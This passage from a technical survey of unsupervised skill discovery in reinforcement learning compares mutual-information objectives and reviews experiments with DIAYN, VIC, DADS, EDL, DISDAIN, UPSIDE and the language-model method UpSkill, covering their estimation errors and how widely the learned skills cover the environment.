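where the average runs over the states that skill z visits. If the discriminator always gives one skill a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.1 in their own states, the agent should choose the first nine times as often.

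With exact probabilities and finished skills, this freedom can only help, as in the two-step example where some outcomes need more weight than others. During training, however, a skill that is hard to recognise can end up running less often, so it gets less practice and the discriminator sees fewer examples of it, which makes it even harder to recognise. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to the Matthew effect, the tendency of early advantages to grow.

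Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by training 50 skills on the half cheetah, a balancing pole and a car on a hill, once with a uniform prior and once with a learned one. They measured the effective number of skills, exp(H(Z)), which is 50 when all skills are equally likely. Learning the prior reduced this number by a factor of about ten. A learned prior also did poorly in the imitation tasks. They present the result as a comparison with VIC, but their version of VIC is DIAYN with a learned prior, so the experiment isolates the effect of the prior and doesn't test the rest of the original method. Later work has often fixed the prior too. For example, *IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) does so while keeping VIC's final-state objective.

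### VIC with explicit and implicit options

VIC gives its reward once, when the option ends. The agent draws an option, follows it until it chooses a termination action, and receives log q − log p, where q is the discriminator's probability for that option given the first and last states, and p is the option's prior probability. The discriminator then trains on the final state alone. If the prior is learned, the agent becomes more likely to repeat options that received a high reward.

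In this explicit version, each option is a label, as in DIAYN. Gregor and colleagues tested it with the 30 options on the noisy grid described earlier, where a random push followed one step in five. After training, different options ended in different, compact areas of the grid. The method worked with a simple linear model but failed with neural networks, apparently because the reward kept changing while the policy was learning from it. Alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed solved the problem for a small set of options. With a continuous range of options, only some runs succeeded.

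The implicit version, in which the option is the trajectory itself, uses two models of the actions. One is the policy, which acts without knowing where it will end. The other predicts the same actions with the final observation as an additional input. The reward is

r = Σₜ [log q(aₜ | history, final state) − log π(aₜ | history)]

An action counts to the extent that it can be inferred from the final state. If the agent turns left or right with equal probability and the two turns lead to different places, that choice contributes log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If both lead to the same place, it contributes nothing. Training is easier because the second model can learn even from a purely random policy, and because it learns to predict real actions, whose meanings don't shift as those of arbitrary labels do.

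In the four-room world, 25-step trajectories ended almost uniformly across the reachable cells. Another test showed the agent a pair of handwritten digits. Its actions could change which digits appeared, but the image used for each digit was picked at random from many. The agent reached 4.6 nats, equivalent to 99.5 states, out of 100 possible digit pairs. The variety of images alone gave no reward, because the final image had to reveal something about the actions.

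Agents also did much better when they could react to events along the way. In the largest noisy version of the four rooms, agents that could see their location achieved the equivalent of 45.9 distinguishable final states, compared with 4.7 for agents that had to commit to a sequence of actions at the start.

The discriminator bounds the information in the final state from below. Modhe and colleagues prove a bound from above:

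I(Z;S_f|S₀) ≤ Σₜ I(Z;Aₜ|Sₜ,S₀)

Here S₀ and S_f are the first and last states. An option can influence where the agent ends only by influencing its actions along the way. Modhe and colleagues penalise this influence at every step, so it becomes concentrated in a few states where the choice of action matters most. They propose these states as useful sub-goals. They note that the inequality does not hold for DIAYN, which adds up the information in every visited state.

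### Why implicit VIC fails in random worlds

Kwon tested the implicit version in small worlds shaped like a line, a grid and a tree. When actions were deterministic, it quickly reached the maximum mutual information, and its final states were spread uniformly. In the four-room world, it reached almost every state available within 25 steps.

Implicit VIC settled on a worse solution in a version of the line with random moves, where the agent went in its chosen direction only 70% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. It failed most clearly in a 15 by 15 grid with 35 rooms, where a move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise left the agent in place. There, it never learned to reach the distant rooms.

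The cause is the omission seen in the coin-toss example: the reward compares only the probabilities of actions and ignores those of transitions. Kwon derives the missing part as

b = Σₜ log [p(sₜ₊₁ | history, aₜ, final state) / p(sₜ₊₁ | history, aₜ)]

In a world without randomness, both probabilities are 1 and b is zero. Suppose instead that the agent can reach a room only if a move with a 70% chance of success works at a particular moment. If the agent ended in that room, the move must have succeeded, so the reward omits log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.5 bits. For ten such moves, it would omit about 5.1 bits, enough to identify one room among 35. The omission grows with the length of the route, so it makes distant rooms look less valuable than they are, whereas an equal omission on every trajectory would be harmless. Explicit options avoid the problem because their reward compares probabilities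 of labels, which contain no transitions.

Kwon's remedy is to learn the two transition probabilities and add their ratio to the reward. One algorithm requires the number of states in advance. A second avoids this by adding a little noise to the states and modelling them as a mixture of Gaussians. Both reached the maximum in the small random worlds, and the second reached all 35 rooms. The corrected estimate approaches the true mutual information as the learned models improve, but it is no longer a lower bound, because errors in the transition models can make it too high as well as too low.

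### Recent methods built on the same reward

Researchers still use the DIAYN reward, usually with extra guidance about which differences matter. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* applies it to a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions, on which plain DIAYN produced no meaningful behaviour. The method first trains the discriminator on 20 recorded human motions, such as walking and punching, so that each motion has its own direction in the space of skills. An agent running the skill for a motion then gets a higher reward the closer its states are to that motion. Skills between the recorded directions produce variations, such as sidestepping along a curve.

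The paper acknowledges that a discriminator can tell skills apart by minor differences. It considers METRA, which rewards skills for travelling far through a learned space, as an alternative, but METRA worked poorly for repetitive movement. A walking body returns to nearly the same pose after each cycle, so its net displacement and reward over the cycle are close to zero. A discriminator can reward every pose in the cycle because its reward depends only on recognising the motion.

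## What does the forward form reward when a state model estimates it?

When a learned model estimates the state probabilities, the forward form rewards an agent for reaching states that the model gives a higher probability under the current skill than on average across skills. DADS, the best-known method of this kind, rewards skills for changing the state in distinct and predictable ways at each step, which isn't the same as rewarding wide coverage.

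### Two estimates with opposite errors

The forward form needs two distributions over states, p(s|z) for each skill and the average p(s). For p(s|z), the agent can fit a density model q(s|z), which assigns a probability density to every possible state. Splitting the logarithm as for the classifier gives

−H(S|Z) = E[log q(s|z)] + E[D(p(·|z)‖q(·|z))]

As before, dropping the divergence leaves a lower bound, E[log q(s|z)]. If a second model m(s) approximates the average distribution, the same step gives

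H(S) = −E[log m(s)] − D(p‖m)

Here the error has the opposite sign, and −E[log m(s)] is never smaller than the true state entropy. Adding the two estimates gives

E[log q(s|z)] − E[log m(s)] = I(S;Z) − E[D(p(·|z)‖q(·|z))] + D(p‖m)

The estimate can be too high or too low. In the three-cell corridor, the true mutual information is 0.5 bits. With perfect skill models and an m(s) that gives each cell a probability of 1/3, the estimate is 1.58 − 1 = 0.58 bits. With a perfect m(s) and skill models that give a probability of 0.4 to each cell the skill visits and 0.2 to the one it doesn't, the estimate is 1.5 − 1.32 = 0.18 bits.

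*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) points out that, in general, a difference between two such entropy estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains that if p(s|z) is known exactly, the only error is in m(s), so the estimate is an upper bound.

The lower bound returns if m(s) is the average of the skill models themselves, weighted by the skill prior. The reward is then

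log [q(s|z) / Σ_z′ p(z′) q(s|z′)]

By Bayes' rule, this equals log q̃(z|s) − log p(z), where q̃(z|s) is the skill posterior implied by the state models. It is the reverse-form reward with q̃ as the classifier, and it has the same ceiling of log N when the skills are equally likely. With the inaccurate skill models in the corridor, it gives an estimate of 0.21 bits, which is below 0.5.

Campos and colleagues use this construction in their simplified version of DADS, which models states instead of changes of state. With a short list of skills, it differs from their reverse-form baseline only in how it gets its classifier. The baseline trains the classifier directly, while the forward method learns which states each skill produces and compares them across skills.

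### How DADS computes its reward

DADS maximises the information that the next state adds about the skill once the current state is known:

I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z)

This is the forward form applied to a single step, so it favours next states that vary across skills but are predictable within each one. Sharma and colleagues train a network q(s′|s,z), which they call skill-dynamics, to predict the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward is

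r = log q(s′|s,z) − log [(1/L) Σᵢ q(s′|s,zᵢ)]

where z₁ to z_L are skills drawn from the prior. For a continuous range of skills, Sharma and colleagues use L = 500. For a short list, they average over every skill.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw skills from the prior and run each for a whole episode. For the simulated ant, one round consists of 2,000 steps, or about ten episodes.
2. Fit q(s′|s,z) to the recorded transitions by maximum likelihood.
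3. Compute the reward for each transition with the updated model.
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic, as in DIAYN.

The original DADS needs new data for each round of training. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts DADS to learn from data that earlier versions of the policy collected. This made the method efficient enough to train D'Kitty, a small, physical four-legged robot.

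Drawing a limited number of skills adds another error. The reward subtracts the logarithm of a sampled average, which is too low on average, so the reward is too high on average. Suppose 100 equally likely skills each lead to a different next state. The correct reward is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. With only ten draws, the current skill is missing from the sample 90% of the time. The average is then close to zero, and the reward can be enormous. If the current skill appears once, the reward is only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* uses the reverse form partly for this reason. According to its appendix, the sampled average is biased, and drawing enough skills for every starting state would take far more computation than training a skill predictor.

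### Assuming that any skill could be running

The exact p(s′|s) is an average of p(s′|s, z) over skills, with each skill weighted by p(z|s), the probability that it is running in state s. DADS weights the skills by the prior p(z) instead, which treats the skill as independent of the current state.

The difference matters once skills visit different states. Suppose skill 1 always stays in the left half of a corridor and skill 2 in the right half. The current cell already identifies the skill, so the next state adds no information about it and the exact objective is zero. DADS instead compares what skill 1 does in a left-hand cell with what its model predicts skill 2 would do there. If the model predicts a clearly different move, the reward is 1 bit. But that prediction is a guess, because skill 2 has never been in that cell.

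When the average includes every skill, the expected reward cannot exceed the information that the two states together carry about the skill, but it can exceed I(S′;Z|S), the quantity DADS is meant to maximise. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation gives an "improper lower bound". They argue that it is reasonable for walking robots, whose skills should work from any state, and report satisfactory results.

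They also tried to make the assumption true by drawing a new skill at every step, so that the current state was independent of the skill about to run. This severely slowed learning and produced no useful skills, because z no longer represented a lasting behaviour.

### Why varied steps need not mean wide coverage

The entropy in the DADS objective is H(S′|S), the variety of next states available from each state. It can be high even when the agent stays in a small region. Suppose an agent has two skills and starts each one equally often in either of two neighbouring cells beside a wall. Under skill 1 it always crosses to the other cell, and under skill 2 it walks into the wall and stays put. Given the current cell, the next cell has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing the skill removes all of it. The objective is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for two skills, although the agent never leaves the two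 cells.

Two skills that walk in opposite directions down a long corridor would also earn at most 1 bit per step. The argument that the forward form ensures exploration through an explicit state-entropy term therefore doesn't apply to DADS, whose objective doesn't contain H(S).

Robots trained with DADS nevertheless travel far. Campos and colleagues point out that the method favours gaits in different directions when the state includes the robot's position. A displacement to the north is easy to distinguish from one to the east, and the agent keeps the same skill for the whole episode, so it keeps moving in the same direction and its small displacements add up. Sharma and colleagues reinforce this by training the model to predict changes in the robot's global position while generally hiding that position from the policy. Changes in a joint angle don't accumulate, because the joint soon reaches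 its limit and has to swing back.

### What the robot experiments found

Sharma and colleagues trained DADS on a simulated half cheetah, ant and humanoid. The cheetah learned several ways of running forwards and backwards, but the objective discouraged the flips that DIAYN had found, because landings are hard to predict. The ant was trained with either 20 discrete skills or a continuous two-dimensional range of skills. The continuous range produced more varied paths, and the direction of travel changed smoothly with the skill.

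Sharma and colleagues also measured how consistently the ant repeats a skill. They computed the standard deviation of the ant's position at each step, divided it by the distance travelled from the origin, and averaged over skills. DADS skills varied much less than DIAYN skills, even though the DIAYN discriminator saw only the ant's horizontal position, which DIAYN needed to learn competitive navigation. Limiting the DADS model to horizontal position as well reduced the variation further.

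The paper's explanation for the gap, that predictability is a goal of DADS but not of DIAYN, is incomplete because the exact forward and reverse forms reward predictable skills equally. The two methods also score different things. DIAYN scores the ant's position, so once a skill is in a region that the discriminator recognises, moving around within it does not lower the reward, and the bonus for random actions encourages such wandering. DADS scores every change, so a sideways step can look like another skill and lower the reward. The experiment shows that DADS skills are more repeatable, but not that the form of the mutual information is the reason.

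The learned model also lets the agent plan without further training. Given a goal, a planner proposes sequences of skills, uses q(s′|s,z) to simulate where they would lead, and shifts its proposals towards the best ones. The agent runs the first skill for ten steps, then plans again. DIAYN's discriminator can't be used for this planning because it predicts which skill produced a state, not where a skill will lead.

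In the main planning test, the ant had to reach goals in a square extending 15 units from the origin in each direction. The score was the ant's average distance to the goal over the episode, relative to its initial distance. Sharma and colleagues compared DADS with a leading model-based method that planned over individual actions. They trained that method's model on random movement, on journeys to random goals, or on journeys to the test goal. DADS beat all three versions, and continuous skills did better than the list of 20 discrete ones. However, DADS had its own reward-free training phase beforehand, and its designers had built in the assumption that horizontal position mattered.

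To remove the planner's advantage, a separate comparison used a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which chose a new skill every ten steps. The controller learned to reach goals with DADS skills, although it needed another 200,000 steps of experience per goal to match the planner. It failed with DIAYN skills, which supports the view that erratic skills are hard to combine.

The last test compared DADS with planning to an agent trained directly to reach goals up to 10 units away along each axis. The directly trained agent's performance fell sharply on more distant goals, while that of DADS declined gradually at distances from 5 to 30 metres. When the only reward came from arriving near the goal, the directly trained agent failed to navigate. DADS still performed about as well as it did with a continuous distance reward for goals up to roughly 20 metres away.

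### What a density model must learn

A classifier outputs one probability per skill, however many dimensions the state has, and can ignore anything that doesn't help tell skills apart, but a density model must account for every dimension. If the true standard deviation of each dimension is 0.5 but the model assumes 1, this error alone lowers the estimate of −H(S|Z) by 0.46 bits per dimension, or about 9 bits for a state with 20 dimensions.

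DADS avoids part of this problem by using the same model for both terms. If the model predicts the same value for every skill in some dimension, the error there appears in both terms and cancels. Sharma and colleagues also simplify the task by predicting the change s′ − s instead of the whole next state. Their model mixes four Gaussian distributions (bell-shaped curves) with learned centres and fixed widths.

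The fixed width determines how much skills must differ to earn a reward. For example, two equally likely skills might move a robot equally far in opposite directions, each modelled by a Gaussian of standard deviation 1. Steps of half a unit then earn 0.32 bits, steps of one unit earn 0.82, and steps of two units earn almost 1. A sharp enough classifier could give the full bit even for tiny steps, as with the robot that lifts a limb 9 or 10 cm. DADS measures changes relative to their spread in each batch of data, so the difference needed for a given reward shifts as the agent's behaviour changes.

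The assumed shape also determines the reward where the agent has never been. In the same example, with centres at −1 and +1, the second skill earns 0.82 bits for a step of +1, 0.97 for a step of +2 and more than 0.99 for a step of +3, even if it has never taken a step that large. The ratio keeps rising because the other skill's density falls faster. Campos and colleagues also found that, in a maze, their simplified version of DADS gave some skills the highest reward in an unexplored area, which they attribute to the Gaussian assumption. Exact probabilities, with their convention for unseen states, would give zero there.

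A Gaussian measures distance in a straight line, even through walls, so this doesn't always help exploration. Campos and colleagues found that the Gaussian rewards in their own method created misleading local optima in the same maze, where an agent could get stuck close to a target that it could reach only by a detour. They had to add a technique for escaping local optima so that the agent could learn the skills.

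Classifiers also extrapolate. In the maze, the discriminator divided the whole area into regions, including parts that no skill had visited, and gave nearly the same reward throughout each region. Once a skill had entered its region, going further barely changed its reward. Combined with a bonus for random actions, this produced erratic paths. The bell-shaped rewards in Campos and colleagues' method give a clearer direction at every point, but they also create the misleading optima.

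### UpSkill and the likelihoods of a language model

A language model needs no separate density model, because it computes the probability of every token, or word fragment, that it writes. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to train models to answer the same question in several distinct ways. The skill is a label, such as "Strategy 3", added to the question. The aim is to raise pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.

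For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the reward is

r = Σₜ log [p(yₜ|x,z,y_<t) / ((1/N) Σ_z′ p(yₜ|x,z′,y_<t))]

where y_<t stands for the tokens already written. All the probabilities come from the model in training, and the average covers all N strategies, so neither a learned density nor sampling error enters the calculation.

However, the average gives every strategy the same weight at every token, even if the earlier tokens have already revealed which strategy is in use. DADS makes the same approximation when it replaces p(z|s) with p(z). Suppose one strategy writes only the letter A and another only B, whatever text comes before. A two-letter answer carries 1 bit of information about the strategy, but the reward is 1 bit for each letter, or 2 bits in total. The conditional probabilities are exact and only the average is wrong, so the expected reward is an upper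 bound on the mutual information and can exceed log N.

Shah and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested them on 500 others. Each model gave one answer for each of five strategies. For each reward, the table compares the original model with the trained run that had the highest pass@5.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Reward for correctness | Correctness and mutual information |
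|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | pass@5 | 86.0% | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| | pass@1 | 53.4% | 58.5% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | pass@5 | 90.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| | pass@1 | 77.0% | 84.2% | 78.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | pass@5 | 70.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% |
| | pass@1 | 31.2% | 36.2% | 20.4% |

The evidence is strongest for Qwen, where all three evaluated runs with the mutual-information reward beat both runs without it on pass@5. For Llama, the gain over the correctness reward was 0.8 percentage points, or four problems out of 500, but single answers were correct less often. The smaller R1 model got worse on both measures. These figures exclude runs in which training visibly collapsed or the mutual-information reward failed to rise.

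Training with mutual information and no reward for correct answers raised pass@5 to 91.2% for both Qwen and Llama, measured on versions saved before training collapsed, but lowered the R1 model's score to 62.0%. Models trained with the additional reward did not generally do better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and using 10 or 20 strategies did not improve pass@k on GSM8K.

The trade-off is clearer in a small arithmetic task. A tiny model trained only for correctness gave nearly the same answer under every label, so pass@1 and pass@5 were both 79.3%. With the mutual-information reward, pass@5 rose to 89.7% but pass@1 fell to 39.0%. In another test, with a penalty for diverging from the original model, the mutual-information reward helped a weaker starting model but not a stronger one.

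Exact likelihoods don't ensure that the differences are useful. Shah and colleagues found that token-level differences tended to reflect formatting or paraphrasing. One Qwen model answered in Spanish under some labels and Chinese under others. In many failed runs, the strategies became separate kinds of gibberish, which are easy to tell apart and almost never correct. An alternative reward based on the meaning of whole answers was meant to avoid this, but its estimates were noisy and often destabilised training.

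## Why do both forms tend to keep the agent in states it already knows?

Both forms tend to keep the agent in familiar states because the agent estimates its reward from states it has already visited. It gets a high reward in a state that reliably identifies the current skill, but about zero in a state it has never seen, until its models have learned from that state. When there are few skills, the agent also gains little by exploring, because it can reach the maximum mutual information within a small area.

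### What an unseen state earns

Campos and colleagues derive this result for N equally likely skills. They assume that the agent knows exactly how often each skill has visited each state so far. The reward, which is the same under both forms, is then

r(s,z) = log p(z|s) + log N

In a state that only skill z visits, p(z|s) is 1 and the reward is log N. In a state that no skill has visited, the conventions described earlier make all N skills equally probable, so the reward is log(1/N) + log N = 0.

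Campos and colleagues also consider a classifier with an extra "background" class for states that no skill has visited. In these states, the classifier would assign all the probability to the background class, leaving none for the skills, so the reward would be minus infinity. Existing methods do not use such a class, but adding one would make new states even less attractive to the agent.

With ten skills and natural logarithms, the rewards are:

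| State | Posterior of the current skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Visited only by the current skill | 1 | 2.30 |
| Visited mostly by the current skill | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Visited equally by all ten skills | 0.1 | 0 |
| Never visited | 0.1, by assumption | 0 |
| Visited mostly by other skills | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Never visited, with a background class | 0 | −∞ |

Without a background class, a skill earns more reward in an unseen state than in another skill's territory, but much less than in its own. The reward therefore gives some encouragement to move into new states while a skill keeps entering other skills' territory, but not once it has a recognisable territory of its own.

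At the start of training, the reward is close to zero in every state. As the skills separate, it rises in some of the visited states but stays at zero in unvisited ones, so the agent strengthens differences already present in its random behaviour.

The zero describes what the agent's data can tell it, not what the state is worth under the exact objective. Suppose a skill moves a small share ε of its time from a familiar state s to a state that no other skill visits. The new state identifies the skill with certainty, so the mutual information changes by about

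ε p(z) [log N − r(s,z)]

This is never negative, because r(s,z) cannot exceed log N. The exact objective therefore never penalizes such a move, ignoring the time the skill spends travelling. The estimated reward does penalize it, because the agent receives the zero first and the higher value only after its models have adjusted.

Even a patient agent gains little from moving to a new state. If a skill has a posterior of 0.9 in its old state, it loses 2.20 nats for every step it spends in the new state before the classifier learns to recognise it there. After that, the skill earns 2.30 nats per step, only 0.105 more than in the old state, so it needs about 21 later steps to make up for each step at zero reward. If the posterior in the old state was already 1, the skill never recovers the loss.

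When Gregor and colleagues introduced VIC, they wrote that an agent should aim for states where it expects to have the most control after learning, not those where it has the most control with its current abilities. A reward computed from past visits measures only the agent's current abilities.

### Experiments in four mazes

Campos and colleagues tested one method of each form in four mazes, where the agent is a point that moves freely in two dimensions. It observes its position but not the walls, so it has to find them by bumping into them. An episode lasts 50 steps of up to 0.95 units along each axis, enough to travel the length of even the longest maze several times.

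The reverse-form method resembles DIAYN without the term that rewards random actions, and the forward-form method is the simplified version of DADS described earlier. Each agent learned ten skills, and Campos and colleagues plotted 20 runs of each skill.

- In a 10 by 10 maze with bottlenecks, most skills under both forms went to different parts of the room where they started. Together they reached no further than an untrained policy with random weights.
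- In a simpler 5 by 5 maze, no skill of either method reached the right-hand side.
- In a corridor 12 units long, both methods learned completely different skills depending on whether the agent started in the middle or at the left end, although the same places were reachable from both.
- In a 7 by 7 maze shaped like a tree, neither method offered a way to direct the skills towards the right-hand side, which Campos and colleagues had chosen as the region of interest.

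The failures are easy to see in the plots, but Campos and colleagues give no coverage scores, so readers can't tell how close the two methods were in coverage to each other or to random movement.

The zero reward also cannot be the whole explanation. In the bottleneck maze, the Gaussian state model gave some skills their highest reward in unexplored areas. Those skills had an incentive to leave the states they already knew, but they did not reach those areas, probably because the route around the walls first led to lower rewards.

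### Explore, Discover and Learn

Campos and colleagues argue that the problem arises because the policy determines the distribution of states from which the agent computes its reward. A policy that stays in one room produces data about that room, and the resulting reward favours staying there. Their method, Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), breaks this loop by fixing the distribution p(s) before the skills start to learn. It has three stages:

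1. Explore. The agent obtains a sample of the states that its skills should cover, usually spread evenly over the environment. The sample can come from an oracle, meaning a source that already knows which states are valid, from a separate exploration policy, or from recordings of human play.
2. Discover. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each state into a code and to reconstruct the state from it. Campos and colleagues allow exactly as many codes as there are skills, so each code stands for a skill and covers one region of the sample. The encoder approximates p(z|s) and the decoder approximates p(s|z).
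3. Learn. The decoder stays fixed, and the policy trains on the reward log q(s|z).

If the decoder is a Gaussian of fixed width σ centred on μ_z, this reward is

log q(s|z) = −‖s − μ_z‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The reward depends only on the agent's distance from the centre of the skill's region, not on whether any skill has been there before. On the 16-cell grid with four skills, sampling states evenly would ideally give each skill one quadrant. Four skills in neighbouring cells would then receive less reward than four skills that each went to their own quadrant, although the exact mutual information would be the same.

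EDL could in principle use the reverse form, but Campos and colleagues chose the forward form because their encoder assigns each state to exactly one skill. With that encoder, a reverse-form reward would be 1 inside a skill's region and 0 outside. The agent would have no guidance toward the region until it happened to enter it, and no reason to prefer one state over another once inside.

EDL spread its skills over the whole 5 by 5 maze, both with an oracle and with State Marginal Matching, a method that trains exploration policies to visit states as evenly as possible. In the corridor, it learned similar skills from both starting positions. In the tree-shaped maze, the skills covered the area the sample came from, whether that was the whole maze or only the right-hand side.

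State Marginal Matching did not explore the bottleneck maze effectively, however, so an oracle had to supply the states. The agent also needed a technique called Sibling Rivalry to escape the misleading local optima described earlier. The comparison in that maze is uneven because EDL received a sample of the states that the other methods had to find themselves. EDL lets a separate method handle exploration, but it still depends on that exploration succeeding.

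Campos and colleagues say that EDL optimises the same objective as earlier methods. It starts from the same formula, but its final reward omits the entropy of the states the policy visits. A policy that maximises log q(s|z) moves towards the centre of its skill's region and doesn't have to reproduce the whole distribution p(s).

### A bonus for disagreement between classifiers

*Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) keeps the reverse-form objective but changes how the agent handles uncertainty. A classifier can be uncertain because several skills visit the same state, in which case it will stay uncertain until the skills change. It can also be uncertain because the state is new, in which case more data would resolve the uncertainty. The ordinary reward is low in both cases, so the agent avoids new states just as it avoids states where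 its skills overlap. Strouse and colleagues call this "pessimistic exploration".

Their remedy trains several classifiers from different random starting points and adds a bonus where they disagree. With K classifiers q₁ to q_K, the bonus, called DISDAIN, is

H[(1/K) Σᵢ qᵢ(z|s)] − (1/K) Σᵢ H[qᵢ(z|s)]

This bonus is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In an example with two classifiers and two skills, both classifiers give each skill a probability of 1/2 in a familiar state that both skills visit equally often. The average prediction and the individual predictions all have 1 bit of entropy, so the bonus is zero. In a new state, one classifier might give skill 1 a probability of 1, while the other gives skill 2 a probability of 1. The average prediction still has 1 bit of entropy, but the individual predictions have none, so the bonus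 is 1 bit.

As the agent returns to a state, the classifiers learn from the same data and their predictions converge, so the bonus fades and leaves the original reward. The method relies on the classifiers making different predictions in new states. If they all assigned equal probability to every skill there, the bonus would be zero.

Strouse and colleagues first tested DISDAIN in a grid world of 104 cells in four rooms, where the reward depended only on the final state. The agent started in a corner, could reach 103 of the cells within its 20 steps, and had 128 skill labels. The classifier was a table with a separate entry for each cell, so what it learned in one cell could not carry over to another.

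The effective number of skills is 2 raised to the power of the average reward in bits. Without a bonus, agents never exceeded 30 skills and barely left the first room. With the DISDAIN bonus, they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90, which is close to the maximum. The maximum is below 103, the number of reachable cells, because 128 equally likely labels cannot divide evenly among them. If 25 cells take two labels each and the other 78 take one, the mutual information is 6.61 bits, or about 98 skills.

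These results come from the best ten of 20 runs for each method. The bonus also slowed learning and made the outcome more variable. Using several classifiers without the bonus helped only slightly, so the gain came mainly from rewarding their disagreement. A simpler bonus based on how often the agent has finished in each cell worked about as well as DISDAIN in this small world.

Counting visits is impractical in video games, where the agent almost never sees the same image twice. Strouse and colleagues therefore compared DISDAIN with random network distillation, a common bonus for unfamiliar images, on 57 Atari games. Each agent had 64 labels, and each skill lasted 20 steps. The table shows the number of games in which each bonus increased the effective number of skills, averaged over three runs.

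| Change to the basic method | Games with more skills | Gain of more than 5 skills | Gain of more than 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Several classifiers, no bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 28 | 2 | 1 |

DISDAIN helped in most of the 57 games, but the gain was five skills or fewer in 39 of them. Random network distillation helped in about half, which is what chance would produce, and it harmed skill learning when its weight was high enough to matter. Strouse and colleagues suggest that this is because the method was designed for task rewards that stay the same, whereas the reward for a skill changes as the agent learns the other skills.

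Their implementation also sets negative rewards to zero, which they found generally helpful. In the example with ten skills, this raises the reward in another skill's territory from −0.69 to zero, the same as in an unseen state. New states therefore lose the one advantage they had under the ordinary reward, and only the bonus gives the agent an incentive to explore.

### Skills that travel first and spread out afterwards

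Random actions can widen coverage, but they also make a skill's destination less predictable. *Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between coverage and directedness, meaning how reliably a skill reaches a particular region. DIAYN mixes the two by rewarding random actions throughout the episode. The paper's method, UPSIDE, separates them in time. Each skill first travels to a region (the directed part), then moves at random around it (the diffusing part).

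The classifier is given only the states from the diffusing part. As in the argument for DIAYN's random actions, overlapping movements make skills harder for the classifier to tell apart, so the directed parts learn to go further apart. The diffusing part rules out arrangement A on the 16-cell grid, where each skill stays in a single cell, because a skill that has to wander after it arrives always occupies a larger area, which must not overlap with those of other skills.

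UPSIDE also adjusts the number of skills. It adds skills as long as the classifier gives each skill an average probability of at least 0.8 in that skill's own states. If any skill falls below 0.8, UPSIDE removes the least recognisable one. Kamienny and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, this procedure maximises a lower bound on the mutual information. The right threshold is hard to calculate, so they use 0.8 everywhere. They also average probabilities instead of their logarithms, so the proof does not apply exactly to the algorithm they tested.

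Once a group of skills has passed the test, UPSIDE starts new skills from the places where the old ones end. The skills form a tree, and the agent runs a skill by following every directed part along its branch. It can therefore travel far while learning only short stretches at a time.

Kamienny and colleagues measured coverage in two mazes of 50 by 50 units by dividing each into 100 squares and counting how many the skills reached. One maze was a larger version of Campos and colleagues' bottleneck maze, and the other was U-shaped. They averaged the results over three training runs and switched off the random variation in the trained skills' actions.

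| Method | Number of skills | Squares reached, bottleneck maze | Squares reached, U-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| DIAYN | 10 | 17.7 | 14.7 |
| DIAYN | 50 | 30.0 | 25.3 |
| EDL with an oracle | 50 | 33.3 | 52.3 |
| UPSIDE without the tree | 50 | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| UPSIDE | 57 and 51 on average | 85.7 | 71.3 |

These figures quantify what Campos and colleagues had shown in plots. With ten skills, DIAYN reached fewer squares than random actions, and with 50 it reached about as many. A 50-skill version of State Marginal Matching, which adds a bonus for rarely visited states, reached 28 squares in the bottleneck maze and 25 in the other, so a novelty bonus was not enough by itself.

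An agent can fail to reach states even when it is told which ones to cover. EDL reached only a third of the bottleneck maze, although an oracle supplied the states. Its autoencoder divided the maze sensibly, but the policy did not learn to reach many of the regions. Kamienny and colleagues attribute this to difficulties with exploration and overly sparse rewards.

UPSIDE's advantage in the bottleneck maze came largely from the tree, which raised coverage from about 51 squares to 86. When each directed and diffusing part lasted 50 steps instead of ten, coverage fell to 52. The diffusing part also mattered, because DIAYN skills arranged in a similar tree without it reached only 38 squares. However, UPSIDE requires that the agent be able to return to the same starting point after each episode, and the classifier must be given a suitable description of the state, such as the agent's coordinates.

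### Is the objective or the data at fault?

Campos and colleagues consider mutual information a sound objective and attribute poor coverage to the difficulty of optimising it. They argue that an agent that learns only from its own data cannot estimate the value of states it hasn't visited.

One way to test whether poor optimisation explains an agent's poor coverage is to compare the mutual information it achieves with the maximum it could achieve. A large gap means the agent has failed to optimise the objective. If there is almost no gap and coverage is still poor, better optimisation will not help, because the objective is already nearly maximised.

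In the four-room experiment, agents without a bonus learned at most 30 skills, or about 4.9 of the 6.6 bits available. DISDAIN closed most of this gap by changing how the agent explored, without changing the reward it eventually settled on. Coverage also improved, as the exact objective requires when there are more labels than reachable cells and only the final state counts. This is strong evidence that learning from its own data can be what holds an agent back.

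The DIAYN agents in Kamienny and colleagues' experiments show the opposite pattern. The classifier identified the skills with good accuracy even with 50 skills in the mazes or 20 on simulated robots, most often because the agents had learned skills that stopped somewhere. The ant's skills took a few steps and then hovered close to the start. These agents had found distinguishable skills without covering much ground, and a more accurate classifier would have given them little reason to go further. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) also criticizes the mutual-information objective because simple, static skills can satisfy it.

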